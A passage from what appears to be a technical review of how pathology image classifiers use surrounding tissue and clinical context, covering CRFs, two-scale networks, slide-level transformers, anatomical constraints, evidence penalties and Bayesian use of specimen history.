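Here $x_i$ is the local classifier's label for cell $i$ and $y_i$ is its final label. The first term is higher when a cell keeps its original label, and the second is higher when neighbours have the same label. $Z$ makes the probabilities of all label combinations add up to 1. In this version, combinations with higher energy are more probable, though many textbooks reverse the sign.

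As an invented example, suppose a label scores 1 point for matching the local classifier's output and 0.6 for each agreement with the surrounding tissue. The local classifier has labelled a cell "epidermis", but the cell has one stromal neighbour. "Epidermis" scores 1 and "stroma" scores 0.6, so the cell keeps its label. If two low-magnification views also place the cell in stroma, the three agreements give "stroma" a score of 1.8 and a probability of $e^{1.8}/(e^{1.8}+e^{1}) = 0.69$.

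In *Superpixel-Based Conditional Random Fields (SuperCRF)*, Zormpas-Petridis, Failmezger and colleagues (2019) built such a model for melanoma, a skin cancer. A neural network first found cells at 20× magnification and labelled them as cancer, stroma, epidermis or lymphocyte. A second classifier divided the 5× and 1.25× images into superpixels, small areas of fairly uniform appearance, and labelled each by its tissue. The superpixels were about 70 µm wide at 5× and 280 µm wide at 1.25×. The CRF then linked each cell to other cells within 15 µm and to the superpixels that contained it.

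| Context used by the CRF | Accuracy | Errors among 4,059 cells |
|---|---|---|
| None (cell classifier alone) | 84.63% | 624 |
| Neighbouring cells | 87.61% | 503 |
| Neighbouring cells and 1.25× regions | 90.79% | 374 |
| Neighbouring cells and 5× regions | 91.70% | 337 |
| All three | 96.48% | 143 |

The full model improved accuracy by 11.85 percentage points, removing about three-quarters of the errors. Neighbouring cells contributed little, probably because the average cell had only 1.3 neighbours within 15 µm. Many of the original errors were stromal or cancer cells labelled as epidermis, and these are easy to correct with a view of the wider region.

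The test cells came from three slides, and the researchers had trained the CRF on two. Adding both magnifications raised accuracy by 8.9 points over neighbouring cells alone, more than the combined 3.2 and 4.1 points that each added separately. This is surprising for two views of the same tissue and may not hold on other slides. The printed formula also doesn't quite match the paper's description. Its pair term favours two neighbours both keeping their original labels, while the paper describes a term that favours neighbours with similar labels, as in the version above.

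Zormpas-Petridis and colleagues exempted lymphocytes from the CRF. These immune cells spread through both tumour and stroma, so their neighbours don't reliably indicate their type. Some cancer cells, including those of lobular breast cancer and Gleason pattern 5, can lie singly in the stroma. A CRF that favours agreement between neighbours would tend to relabel them as stroma, and developers can't exempt cancer cells when the classifier's purpose is to find them.

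A CRF works on top of any cell classifier without retraining it. However, SuperCRF needed pathologists to outline regions of tissue as well as label cells. Its formula also uses the cell classifier's labels but not its probabilities, so it can change a high-probability label as easily as a low-probability one. With three possible labels, 1,000 cells have $3^{1000}$ combinations, which is too many to check, so the software approximates the best one by repeatedly updating each cell's probabilities using those of the cells linked to it.

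### Adding up evidence on a grid

*Spatially refined transformer embeddings for accurate histopathology tissue classification* (Niedziela and Cyganek, 2026) applies a similar idea to prostate patches without a CRF. The patches are 256 pixels (about half a millimetre) wide at 5× magnification and overlap by half, so most points on the slide lie in four patches. The method lays a grid over the slide and averages the log-odds of all patches that cover each square. It then makes a new prediction for every patch that touches a square whose average exceeds 0.99, a probability of about 0.73.

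Across eight versions of the classifier, this refinement raised the accuracy in separating cancer from other tissue by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. The best version improved from 90.5% to 92.3%. The F1 scores improved less, by 0.002 to 0.013.

The equations do not make clear what produced these gains. The text describes re-predicting both uncertain and confident areas, but the equations select only patches near strong evidence. They also multiply each patch's log-odds by +1 if its label is cancer and −1 if it is not. A patch with a probability of 0.1 has log-odds of −2.2, which this step turns into +2.2, the same value as for a patch at 0.9. As printed, the map therefore measures confidence in either label. An unchanged network would also return the same answer for an unchanged patch, so the new prediction must follow some further rule. Niedziela and Cyganek have released their code, which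 should show what they ran.

The overlap also complicates the comparison, because averaging four predictions that include the same tissue can reduce noise even if the wider surroundings contribute nothing. Repeating the experiment with patches that do not overlap would help separate the effect of averaging from the effect of context.

This refinement needs only coordinates and the existing predictions, but it handles just two labels. It also shares the main risk of smoothing, which is that it can relabel a small focus of cancer to match the surrounding patches. Such an error would hardly change the average accuracy over all patches.

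### Networks that look at two scales

A CRF or a grid adjusts labels after the local classifier has predicted them, whereas a two-scale network uses the surrounding tissue while predicting the label.

Layers that add surrounding tissue to a local prediction address a trade-off. Many image networks take a small input of fixed size, so a wider view means less detail. Czyzewski, Daniel and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning approach for biopsy-based identification of eosinophilic esophagitis*, measured this trade-off for an allergic disease of the oesophagus that pathologists diagnose partly by counting eosinophils, a type of immune cell. They trained the same kind of network on images prepared in four ways, and tested each version on 63 images with the disease and 63 without.

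| Input | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image shrunk to 224 pixels | 65.1% | 88.9% |
| Whole image shrunk to 1,000 pixels | 74.6% | 96.8% |
| 448-pixel patches shrunk to 224 pixels | 82.5% | 87.3% |
| 224-pixel patches at full detail | 82.5% | 77.8% |

Shrinking the whole image to 224 pixels made the network miss 22 of the 63 diseased samples, compared with 11 when it used patches. Patches twice as wide as the most detailed ones, at half the detail, gave the same recall and six fewer false alarms. Czyzewski and colleagues conclude that the disease also changes tissue beyond the eosinophils.

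A two-scale network uses both a close-up image and a wider view of the surrounding tissue. *OCELOT* (Ryu, Valero Puche and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset for training such networks, with 673 pairs of images from six organs. One image in each pair is about 0.2 mm wide and has individual cells labelled as tumour or background. The other is about 0.8 mm wide, includes the area shown in the first, and has the cancerous area outlined. Pathologists made both sets of labels.

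The network has two branches. The tissue branch takes the wide image and predicts a map of the cancerous area. The software cuts out the part of the map that matches the small image, enlarges it to the same size, and passes it to the cell branch. The cell branch then locates and labels each cell using the cell's appearance and the map.

The researchers compared this network with one that received only the small image and one that received the pathologists' tissue outline. The last version cannot be used in practice, because new slides have no outline, but it helps estimate how much a good tissue map could contribute. The table gives F1 scores on OCELOT and two other datasets.

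| Source of tissue context | OCELOT, six organs | TIGER, breast | CARP, lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.644 | 0.538 | 0.710 |
| Predicted map, added midway | 0.712 | 0.548 | 0.731 |
| Predicted map, added at the end | 0.651 | 0.533 | 0.726 |
| Pathologists' outline | 0.742 | 0.617 | 0.730 |

On OCELOT, the predicted map gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the pathologists' outline did. The gain on the breast dataset was small enough to be noise. Adding the map at the end helped much less on OCELOT, perhaps because the network had too few steps left to combine it with what it had learned about the cells.

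On OCELOT, the network improved substantially only when it had both the wide image and tissue outlines to train on, reaching an F1 score of 0.712. It scored 0.656 with the wide image but no outlines, and 0.650 with the outlines but only the small image. This fits Li and Su's finding that networks can receive spatial information and make little use of it. In OCELOT, the outlines provided a direct training signal for learning from the wide image.

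Ryu and colleagues also counted how often cells matched the tissue around them:

| Cell | Inside cancerous area | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 67,700 | 5,400 |
| Background | 6,400 | 35,200 |

Labelling every cell only by the tissue area it lies in would be right for about 90% of cells and wrong for the other 11,800, which context makes harder to classify. The 5,400 tumour cells outside the cancerous area may be especially important, since some could have begun to spread. A network could improve its F1 score by relying more on the tissue map while missing more of these cells. Scoring them separately, as with mimics, would reveal this.

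The main drawback of this design is that pathologists have to label cells and outline tissue on the same slides, and most collections don't have both kinds of annotation on the same slides. The software also has to run a second network on the wider image.

Another design builds the map and the context from a single image. Venkatraman, Kavitha and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Go Beyond Visual Features?*, use a network that first makes a rough map of the tissues in a skin cancer patch. It then links tissue types that touch each other in a graph, passes information along the links, and redraws the map. The final maps had a Dice score of 0.816, compared with 0.767 for the best competing network for which the researchers report this score. (The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by their total size, so 1 is perfect.)

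Venkatraman and colleagues did not test their network without the graph, so the improvement may have come from other parts of the design. The graph also has only one node for each tissue type, so two separate nests of tumour in the same patch share a node even if only one lies beside inflamed tissue. Because the graph depends on the rough map, a tissue that the first step misses cannot contribute its own features to the second.

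### Graphs and transformers over a whole slide

Some contextual layers combine the embeddings of every patch on a slide. A transformer that compared every patch with every other would need a lot of computation, because 10,000 patches form 100 million ordered pairs. Practical designs therefore approximate the full comparison or compare only some of the pairs.

Wu, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Spatial-Preserving Hierarchical Representations for Digital Pathology*, use a method called SPAN that compares patches only within small windows. It adjusts each comparison with a learned bonus or penalty based on the distance and direction between the two patches. It then merges neighbouring patches, leaving about a quarter as many, and repeats the process so that each window covers more tissue. A single extra embedding exchanges information with all the patches and carries context across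 the slide.

The researchers compared SPAN with other methods on the CAMELYON-16 lymph node slides, using the same embeddings for each method. They ran the comparison once with ResNet50, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, and once with the pathology encoder UNI.

| Method | Slide accuracy, ResNet50 | Slide accuracy, UNI | Tumour map (Dice), ResNet50 | Tumour map (Dice), UNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
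| No context | 0.857 | 0.980 | 0.742 | 0.896 |
| Graph network | – | – | 0.841 | 0.890 |
| TransMIL | 0.873 | 0.957 | 0.822 | 0.902 |
| SPAN | 0.903 | 0.993 | 0.885 | 0.908 |

Context improved the tumour maps considerably with ResNet50, where SPAN's advantage over no context was 0.143. With UNI, that advantage fell to 0.012, and the graph network did slightly worse than no context. Replacing ResNet50 with UNI improved the maps by 0.154, more than adding SPAN to ResNet50 did. This may be because UNI already recognises tumour reliably from a single patch, so adding neighbouring patches corrects fewer errors.

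Context helped more on other tasks. On a dataset of HER2-tested breast cancers, SPAN improved the tumour maps by 0.062 even with UNI, and on another breast dataset by 0.069. A stronger encoder therefore doesn't always make a contextual layer redundant.

The UNI results for labelling whole CAMELYON-16 slides are too close to rank the methods with confidence. Each test used about 60 slides, so scores of 0.980 and 0.993 differ by less than one slide per test. TransMIL's accuracy was lower than attention pooling's by between one and two slides.

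SPAN's survival results look much stronger but are less convincing. The supplement to *Learning Spatial-Preserving Hierarchical Representations for Digital Pathology* reports a C-index of 0.647 for patients with low-grade brain tumours, while seven competing methods scored between 0.394 and 0.438, all worse than chance (0.5). The paper attributes such scores to overfitting and a strict testing procedure. But overfitting would normally bring a model down to about chance, so something else may have gone wrong with these baselines, and a large lead over them is weak evidence that context helps.

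Contextual layers take longer to train. On CAMELYON-16, training took 3.1 seconds per slide for attention pooling, 12.3 for SPAN and 17.0 for TransMIL, according to the same supplement.

### Comparisons with better-trained pooling

Luo, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *nnMIL*, using nearly 40,000 slides, 35 tasks and embeddings from four pathology encoders. Their own method, also called nnMIL, uses attention pooling and does not model spatial organisation. It differs from other attention-pooling networks mainly in its training. Those networks usually process one slide at a time because slides have different numbers of patches. nnMIL randomly samples the same number of patches from each slide, so it can train on balanced batches of many slides.

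nnMIL outperformed seven other methods on average, including TransMIL and a graph network called WiKG. On the eight diagnostic tasks, nnMIL beat the runner-up, ordinary attention pooling, by 2.6–3.8%, depending on the encoder. There were exceptions. Ordinary attention pooling did better than nnMIL at Gleason grading, with an agreement of 0.938 against 0.924, and TransMIL did slightly better at predicting abnormal chromosome numbers.

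If training alone can produce gains of this size, a new contextual layer in a smaller study can seem useful only because its developers trained it more carefully than the methods they compared it with. Luo and colleagues found that larger batches generally improved the competing methods too, though nnMIL stayed ahead of them.

Arrangement may still matter despite this comparison. The coordinate-shuffling tests showed that TransMIL may not receive a slide's true layout. The benchmark also measures average performance on existing collections, which may include few cases where the arrangement contradicts the composition. Luo and colleagues list spatially aware pooling as future work.

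Other comparisons have also had mixed results. *Single GPU Task Adaptation of Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that, in benchmark studies, the best way to combine patches depends heavily on the task and the embeddings. In *MIST*, information from each spot's nearest neighbours improved predictions of gene activity. A summary of the whole slide did not help by itself, but it added 0.007 to the correlation when the model also used information from the neighbours.

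The choice of layer hardly affects the time needed to label a scanned slide. Luo and colleagues measured nearly identical total times for all methods, because the encoder takes up most of the time. The extra work of using a contextual layer is therefore mostly in training and testing it, and in keeping accurate coordinates.

A method can use patch coordinates but ignore which tissues lie next to each other. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) compares five methods, including a "coordinate-aware" one that gives less weight to patches further from the centre of the slide. A patch half a slide's width away counts about 14% as much as one at the centre. If a technician had placed the same section slightly to one side, the weights could change even though the tissue was the same.

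### Teaching embeddings about their neighbours

Developers can also encourage spatial awareness through training and keep a simple pooling method. Nait Saada, Di Proietto and colleagues (2024), in *CARMIL*, place a small graph network between the encoder and the pooling step. It updates each patch's embedding using nearby patches. A temporary second component, the decoder, then tries to work out from the new embeddings alone which patches are neighbours on the slide. The training loss combines this exercise with the main task:

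$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{survival}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{neighbours}}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the two losses have equal weight. The second loss is low when the decoder identifies the neighbours correctly, so minimising it trains the graph network to give nearby patches similar embeddings. The decoder is needed only during training.

The researchers added this to six existing methods and predicted survival in two cancers. The average C-index rose from 0.637 to 0.652 for colon cancer and from 0.631 to 0.636 for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Results improved in nine of the 12 combinations of method and cancer, but most of the changes were smaller than the variation between test sets. Scrambling the graph after training made predictions worse, so the models used it. Part of that loss may come from the unnatural input, as with ResTopoMIL, the network Li and colleagues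 trained to respond to shuffled coordinates.

Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a way to measure "context-awareness". They build two graphs for each slide. One links each patch to its nearest neighbours on the slide, and the other links it to the patches with the most similar embeddings. If $A$ and $A'$ are the tables of links in the two graphs, the score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \lVert S(A) - S(A') \rVert}, \qquad S(A) = (I + \varepsilon^2 D - \varepsilon A)^{-1}$$

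where $D$ records how many links each patch has, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a constant. $S$ measures how closely connected every pair of patches is, including through chains of other patches. The double bars measure the overall difference between the two results. Identical graphs score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they diverge.

CARMIL's embeddings almost always scored higher than the originals. In colon cancer, models with higher scores also tended to predict survival better, but in glioblastoma it was unclear whether context helped.

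The context-awareness score measures whether neighbouring patches have similar embeddings, but a classifier could make predictions without using that similarity. Similarity is also not always desirable. To tell carcinoma in situ from invasive carcinoma, a network needs to distinguish malignant cells from the duct wall beside them. Training that pulls the embeddings of adjacent patches together could blur this boundary while raising the score.

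*Leveraging Spatial Context for Positive Pair Sampling in Histopathology Image Representation Learning* (Quinones Robles, Noree and colleagues, 2025) adds context earlier, while training the encoder. The encoder learns to give similar embeddings to a patch and one of its immediate neighbours, as well as to two altered versions of the same patch, as is usual.

This improved slide labels for all four training methods on all four datasets. With one method, accuracy on colon slides rose from 0.81 to 0.92. Gains were largest with immediate neighbours and generally shrank with distance, because distant patches more often contain a different kind of tissue. When the paired patch could come from anywhere on the slide, one colon result fell from 0.80 to 0.76. Training only on neighbours, without the usual altered versions, also often reduced accuracy.

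These encoders were small, so large pathology foundation models might benefit less. The trained encoder also processes each patch separately. It may have learned what tissue usually lies beside a given kind of patch, but its embedding cannot reflect unusual surroundings in a particular patient.

### Slide-level foundation models

A contextual layer trained for one diagnosis has only as many labels as there are slides, often a few hundred. Developers of slide-level foundation models try to overcome this by training the layer on a very large collection before adapting it to a particular task. *Can We Simplify Slide-level Fine-tuning of Pathology Foundation Models?* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which developers compute embeddings for huge numbers of patches, then train a slide encoder on substitute tasks that do not require the final diagnosis. Some also match slides with written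 pathology reports.

These models differ in whether they can use the arrangement of patches. *MOSAIC* (2026) reports that CHIEF, trained on about 61,000 slides, combines patches by attention pooling, while TITAN, trained on 336,000 slides and 183,000 reports, uses a transformer. ELF combines embeddings from five encoders and also uses attention pooling. *Ensemble learning of pathology foundation models for precision oncology* (2025) explains that ELF's developers chose attention pooling because recent studies had found it as effective as more complicated methods.

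Attention pooling ignores the position of patches no matter how many slides it trains on, so CHIEF and ELF can recognise an arrangement of tissue only if it fits within a patch or affects how a patch looks. A transformer given position information could also learn arrangements that span patches, and a large collection might include enough unusual ones to make this worthwhile. Shuffling the patch coordinates would test whether a given model uses them.

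Grisi and colleagues found that slide-level encoders can also capture information about which hospital a slide came from. A developer who adopts one for its wider view of the tissue therefore still needs to test it on slides from new hospitals.

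## Checks based on anatomy and clinical knowledge

A contextual layer learns from examples which surroundings usually accompany each label. Developers and pathologists can also write such knowledge down as a domain check, a rule or test that a prediction must pass or be reviewed against. Some checks restrict the labels a network can output, some change which parts of the image it relies on, and others compare its prediction with other case information, such as the organ named on the request form and the patient's history.

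Diseased tissue often departs from normal anatomy. Invasive carcinoma, for instance, consists of epithelial cells where healthy epithelium never grows. A check that enforces normal anatomy too strictly can therefore cause a classifier to miss disease.

### Forbidding impossible labels

In skin, the dead outer layer covers the living epidermis, which covers the dermis. A tissue map that puts dermis between the other two is almost certainly wrong, unless the section folded over on the glass. A network that labels each pixel from a small area around it can easily produce such a map. *Dealing with Topological Information within a Fully Convolutional Neural Network* (Decencière, Velasco-Forero and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem in images of laboratory-grown epidermis by preprocessing each image to supply global information that the network could not extract.

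Another approach is to restrict the output. BenTaieb and Hamarneh (2016), in *Topology Aware Fully Convolutional Networks For Histology Gland Segmentation*, did this for glands in the colon. A gland has a central opening, the lumen, with epithelium around it and stroma outside. Their network scores each pixel for three labels: stroma, gland and lumen. A pixel can have or lack each label, so there are eight combinations, but only three are possible: stroma alone, gland alone, and gland with lumen. The probability of a combination $y$ is

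$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{V(y)}{Z} \prod_{r} e^{a_r y_r}$$

where $a_r$ is the network's score for label $r$, and $y_r$ is 1 if the pixel has that label and 0 otherwise. $V(y)$ is 1 for a possible combination and 0 for an impossible one, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, a pixel scores 1 for stroma, 0 for gland and 2 for lumen. The three possible combinations are stroma, with $e^1 = 2.72$, gland alone, with $e^0 = 1$, and gland with lumen, with $e^{0+2} = 7.39$. Dividing each value by their total gives probabilities of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Because a lumen has to be inside a gland, the pixel's probability of lying in a gland is the sum of the last two, 0.76, even though "gland" had the lowest score.

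This is a hard ban, since a combination that $V$ sets to zero is excluded whatever its score. But it applies to each pixel's labels separately, so the network can still place lumen beside stroma with no epithelium between them. BenTaieb and Hamarneh also added a smoothness penalty, which encourages neighbouring pixels of the same tissue to have similar probabilities. The table shows their results on 80 test images. The object Dice score measures how well each predicted gland overlaps a real one.

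| Training | Pixel accuracy | Object Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| With smoothness | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| With smoothness and the label rule | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement in the Dice score came from smoothness. The label rule added only 0.02, much less than the variation between images, and reduced pixel accuracy by 0.10. BenTaieb and Hamarneh consider the rule critical for detecting individual glands. The lower pixel accuracy could be acceptable when a diagnosis depends on whether glands are separate or fused, but these figures are weak evidence that the rule itself helps.

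### Penalties for breaking a rule

A soft penalty discourages unlikely outputs during training without ruling them out. *PrPSeg* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies one to the kidney, using a table of rules for eight structures. For example, mesangial cells lie inside the glomerular tuft, the tuft lies inside its capsule, and the kidney's cortex and medulla do not overlap. Pathologists had outlined only one kind of structure in each training image, but the rules let the network learn something about the others too. In an image with outlined tufts, the penalty rises when the network predicts mesangial cells outside them.

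The penalty raised the average Dice score from 77.89% to 78.66%. Nearly all of the gain came from the two cell types, whose average rose from 66.49% to 68.97%, while the larger structures improved by 0.2 points or less. The cells also had the fewest labelled images, so the rules may help most where labels are scarce. The researchers mainly used tissue with normal structure, so their results don't show how well the rules work in a kidney distorted by disease.

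The tissue graph of Venkatraman and colleagues learns such relations from training images instead of following a written list. It forbids no combination, but the network may still be biased against rare ones because it was trained on few examples of them.

Other penalties concern how many structures there are and how they connect. In *MATCH*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images of colon glands, only a fifth of which came with outlines. For each of the other images, the network made several predictions with random parts switched off. Software then matched glands across these predictions and those from earlier stages of training. Training reinforced the glands that recurred and suppressed the rest.

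This raised the Dice score from 0.862 to 0.909 and reduced the Betti error, which compares the number of separate structures with the number in the reference, from 0.460 to 0.188. A network trained with all the outlines scored 0.928 and 0.149. The method enforces consistency and contains no rule about anatomy, so if the network fuses the same two glands in every prediction, training will reinforce the mistake.

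In *Graph-Theoretic Consistency for Robust and Topology-Aware Semi-Supervised Histopathology Segmentation*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2025) penalise differences in the number and spacing of glands. With outlines for 5% of the images in one colon collection, their method had a Dice score of 82.7%, compared with 81.6% for the best competing method. With outlines for 10% of the images in another, it scored 79.6%, compared with 76.3%. They did not test the network without the penalty or report any measure of gland counts, so the penalty may not be responsible for these gains.

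A network can also satisfy a rule without getting the anatomy right. If a structure has to be in one piece, for example, the network can join two fragments with a line one pixel wide. *Topology-Guaranteed Image Segmentation* (2026) describes this problem and adds a requirement about width. *Constrained Deep Weak Supervision for Histopathology Image Segmentation* (2017) uses an expert's rough estimate of how much of an image is cancer, and penalises the squared difference between that and the network's estimate. Estimates of 30% and 50%, for example, give a squared difference of 0.04. A network can pass this check with the right amount of cancer in the wrong place.

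### Penalising the wrong evidence

Output checks do not test what the network relied on. *From slides (through tiles) to pixels* (2023) argues that networks trained with less detailed labels, such as one per slide instead of one per pixel, have more ways to reach the right answer.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a way to reduce this freedom. An expert marks the parts of an image that should not matter, and the training penalises the network for responding to them. The full loss is

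$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2} +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of label $k$ for image $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct label. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert marked pixel $d$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log-probabilities would change if that pixel, $x_{nd}$, changed slightly. The last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta_i$ small. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the last two terms.

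Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large derivatives in relevant areas because a confident network can properly have small derivatives there, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also left the marked pixels in the image, since an expert's marks may be imprecise.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained without squares. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the network relied on, because the shade was no help in classifying the test images.

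Developers usually choose settings such as the penalty's strength by accuracy on held-out images, but this can mislead them because those images often contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are roughly equal. The method doesn't need marks on every image. In a simpler task, it took about 1,000 marked images, 5% of the set, to make the network switch from one rule to another. When the researchers included marked images in every training batch, 50 were enough.

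The loss has a weakness when there are only two labels. If $p$ is the probability of one label, the derivative in the second term equals $(1 - 2p)$ times the derivative of the log-odds. This factor is −0.9 at $p = 0.95$ but zero at $p = 0.5$, so the network can depend heavily on marked tissue in the cases it is least certain about without being penalised. Penalising the derivative of the log-odds directly would avoid this.

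### Evidence penalties in pathology

On PatchCamelyon, where only the central square determines the label, an expert could mark the whole margin as irrelevant. For DCIS and invasive carcinoma, marking the tissue around the malignant cells as irrelevant would remove the evidence that separates the two diagnoses. Marking regions also can't deal with stain, because it colours the tumour and everything else.

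Müller and Berens studied methods better suited to such image-wide cues. One method splits the embedding into a part for the diagnosis and a part for the confounder, and penalises statistical dependence between the two parts. In their tests on digits, chest X-rays and eye scans, the best models combined this kind of separation with extra copies of underrepresented examples. Müller and Berens did not test penalties on explanations.

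*Active Learning Enhances Classification of Histopathology Whole Slide Images* (2023) steers attention on pathology slides with a loss that rewards high attention scores for patches in regions an expert has marked as relevant. On slides without tumour, the loss pushes all scores towards the same low value so that attention stays evenly spread.

Training a network to attend more to the tumour leaves less attention for the rest of the slide, but the network may still respond to the tumour's stain instead of its structure. In the marker-pen experiment, a network gave high attention to metastases that had no effect on its predictions. Attention training could therefore improve the heat map without improving the evidence the network uses to choose a label.

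Newer methods for medical images penalise the heat map itself. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) keeps the strongest half of the map, $\hat{H}^{+}$, and measures how much of it falls outside the expert's region $M$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = 1 - \frac{\sum \hat{H}^{+} \odot M}{\sum \hat{H}^{+}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the map and the region pixel by pixel. If 70% of the retained map lies inside the region, the loss is 0.3. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) uses a similar measure with a separate region for each abnormality. It doesn't require the map to fill the expert's box, because the box usually includes some healthy tissue, and a network trained to fill the box would learn to spread its evidence over that tissue too.

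A lower loss on these measures shows that the map has changed. To find out whether the network still relies on the unwanted cue, researchers need to test it on images where that cue no longer predicts the label, as with Ross and colleagues' random squares. In pathology, these could be slides from a new hospital or images of the same malignant cells in different surroundings.

### The specimen site and the clinical notes

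Hart argues that AI tools should use the specimen site and the patient's history as pathologists do, adjust their probabilities accordingly, and flag cases where something important is missing. In Hart's example, the vision-language model PathChat received an image of abnormal lymphoid tissue with the note "post-transplant patient" and gave appropriate weight to a lymphoid disorder that follows transplants rather than to a conventional lymphoma. Hart also cites a series in which up to 40% of the alerts from image-only tools came from reactive changes or artefacts that a pathologist who knew the context would dismiss.

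Developers disagree about whether a model should mention such context. *SlideBank* (2026), a system that answers questions about slides, includes the specimen, procedure and site among its clinical concepts. The scoring rules in *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* (2025) mark down any answer that mentions clinical history or anatomical location, because answers are meant to describe only what is visible under the microscope.

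Keeping the patient's history out of the image model at first helps avoid counting the same fact twice, once in the model's answer and again in a later check. A record of the evidence behind each answer, such as the database queries that *Toward Auditable Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in Pathology* (2026) proposes, could help a reviewer notice such double counting.

The stated site can be wrong. If a slide labelled "colon" contains only prostate tissue, someone has probably mixed up two specimens. A classifier restricted to colon diagnoses would choose the closest match and hide the mistake. A check that reports the mismatch could prevent two patients from receiving each other's results.

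### Endometrial glands in a bowel specimen

The glands of the endometrium, the lining of the uterus, do not normally occur in the bowel. But in endometriosis, tissue like the uterine lining grows outside the uterus, sometimes in the bowel wall. A rule that forbids the label "endometrial gland" when the specimen site is "colon" would therefore reject correct labels in these cases.

If a rule forbids the right label, the classifier has to assign another. Glands in the muscle of the bowel wall are also a typical sign of invasive bowel cancer, so the rule could lead it to misdiagnose a benign condition as cancer.

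Probability offers a better way to use the same anatomical knowledge. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before seeing the image by the strength of the image evidence:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{endometriosis})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{no endometriosis})}$$

Suppose the prior odds of endometriosis are 1 to 1,000, and the appearance of the glands is 50 times as common with endometriosis as without it. The odds become 50 to 1,000, or 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. If the patient has had endometriosis before, or has bowel pain that follows the menstrual cycle, the prior odds might instead be 1 to 50. The same image would then give odds of 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

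A soft penalty added to the log-odds can reproduce this calculation. For the first patient, the penalty is $\ln(1/1000) = -6.9$ and the image contributes $\ln 50 = 3.9$, for a total of −3.0. For the second patient, the penalty should shrink to −3.9, which gives a total of zero. A penalty that ignores the history would leave both patients at 5%.

| Check | No suggestive history | Suggestive history |
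|---|---|---|
| Hard ban | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed soft penalty | 5% | 5% |
| Penalty adjusted for history | 5% | 50% |
| Adjusted penalty, with referral above 1% | 5%, a pathologist reviews | 50%, a pathologist reviews |

The size of the penalty also depends on what the classifier's output already includes. If the classifier was trained on ordinary bowel specimens, its 5% may already reflect how rare endometriosis is. Applying the 1-to-1,000 penalty would then count that rarity twice and reduce the odds to 1 in 20,000.

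Even with a well-chosen soft penalty, a classifier that reports only its top choice would miss endometriosis in the first patient, because at 5% it is still not the most likely label. A referral rule can use a much lower threshold. If missing a case is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary review, a review is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds about 1%.

The number of reviews needed to find each case depends on the prior probability of endometriosis. Suppose the suspicious appearance occurs in 80% of specimens with endometriosis and 1.6% of the others. Among 10,010 specimens from patients without a suggestive history, 10 of which contain endometriosis, the rule refers 8 true cases and 160 false alarms, or 21 reviews per case found. Among 510 specimens from patients with a suggestive history, 10 of which contain endometriosis, it refers 8 true cases and 8 false alarms, or two reviews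 per case found. In both groups it misses the two cases without the suspicious appearance.

Referral also adds evidence that the classifier lacks, because a pathologist can look for endometrial stroma around the glands and order further stains. A stain result 20 times as common with endometriosis as without it would raise the first patient's probability of endometriosis from 5% to about 50%, if the result were independent of the original image evidence. The ban requires the fewest reviews, but it finds no cases.

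### Foreign and unfamiliar tissue

Endometrial glands on a bowel slide can also come from another patient. The earlier contamination experiment showed that such fragments can change a network's label, so developers have reason to detect them. The position of the tissue often helps identify its source. Glands embedded in the muscle of the bowel wall belong to the patient, while a loose fragment beyond the edge of the specimen probably does not.

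A simple detector compares each patch's embedding with those of the training patches, and raises an alert if the nearest is too far away. If the encoder was trained on every organ, its training patches may include plenty of endometrium, so an endometrial patch would have close matches. It would stand out if the detector compared it only with bowel patches. The detector may also raise an alert for a new scanner or stain, because embeddings carry information about the laboratory as well as the tissue.

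False alarms could easily outnumber correct alerts. Suppose 30 of 1,000 slides contain foreign tissue, and a detector finds 27 of them but also flags 5% of the other 970. It raises about 76 alerts, and roughly a third are correct. Each alert would need to show the suspicious patches so that a pathologist could quickly dismiss false alarms.

Software could remove flagged patches and run the classifier again, but it should not do so without the pathologist's approval, because for a patient with endometriosis it would remove the diagnostic tissue. Showing the results with and without the patches would let the pathologist see whether the unusual tissue affected the label.

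Hart describes a related check for virtual staining, in which AI predicts what a slide would look like with a different dye. A second model, AQuA, detects 99.8% of false staining patterns, taking one or two seconds per field. The 99.8% figure applies to generated images. Foreign tissue may be harder to detect because it is real and often well stained.

### Intended-use limits

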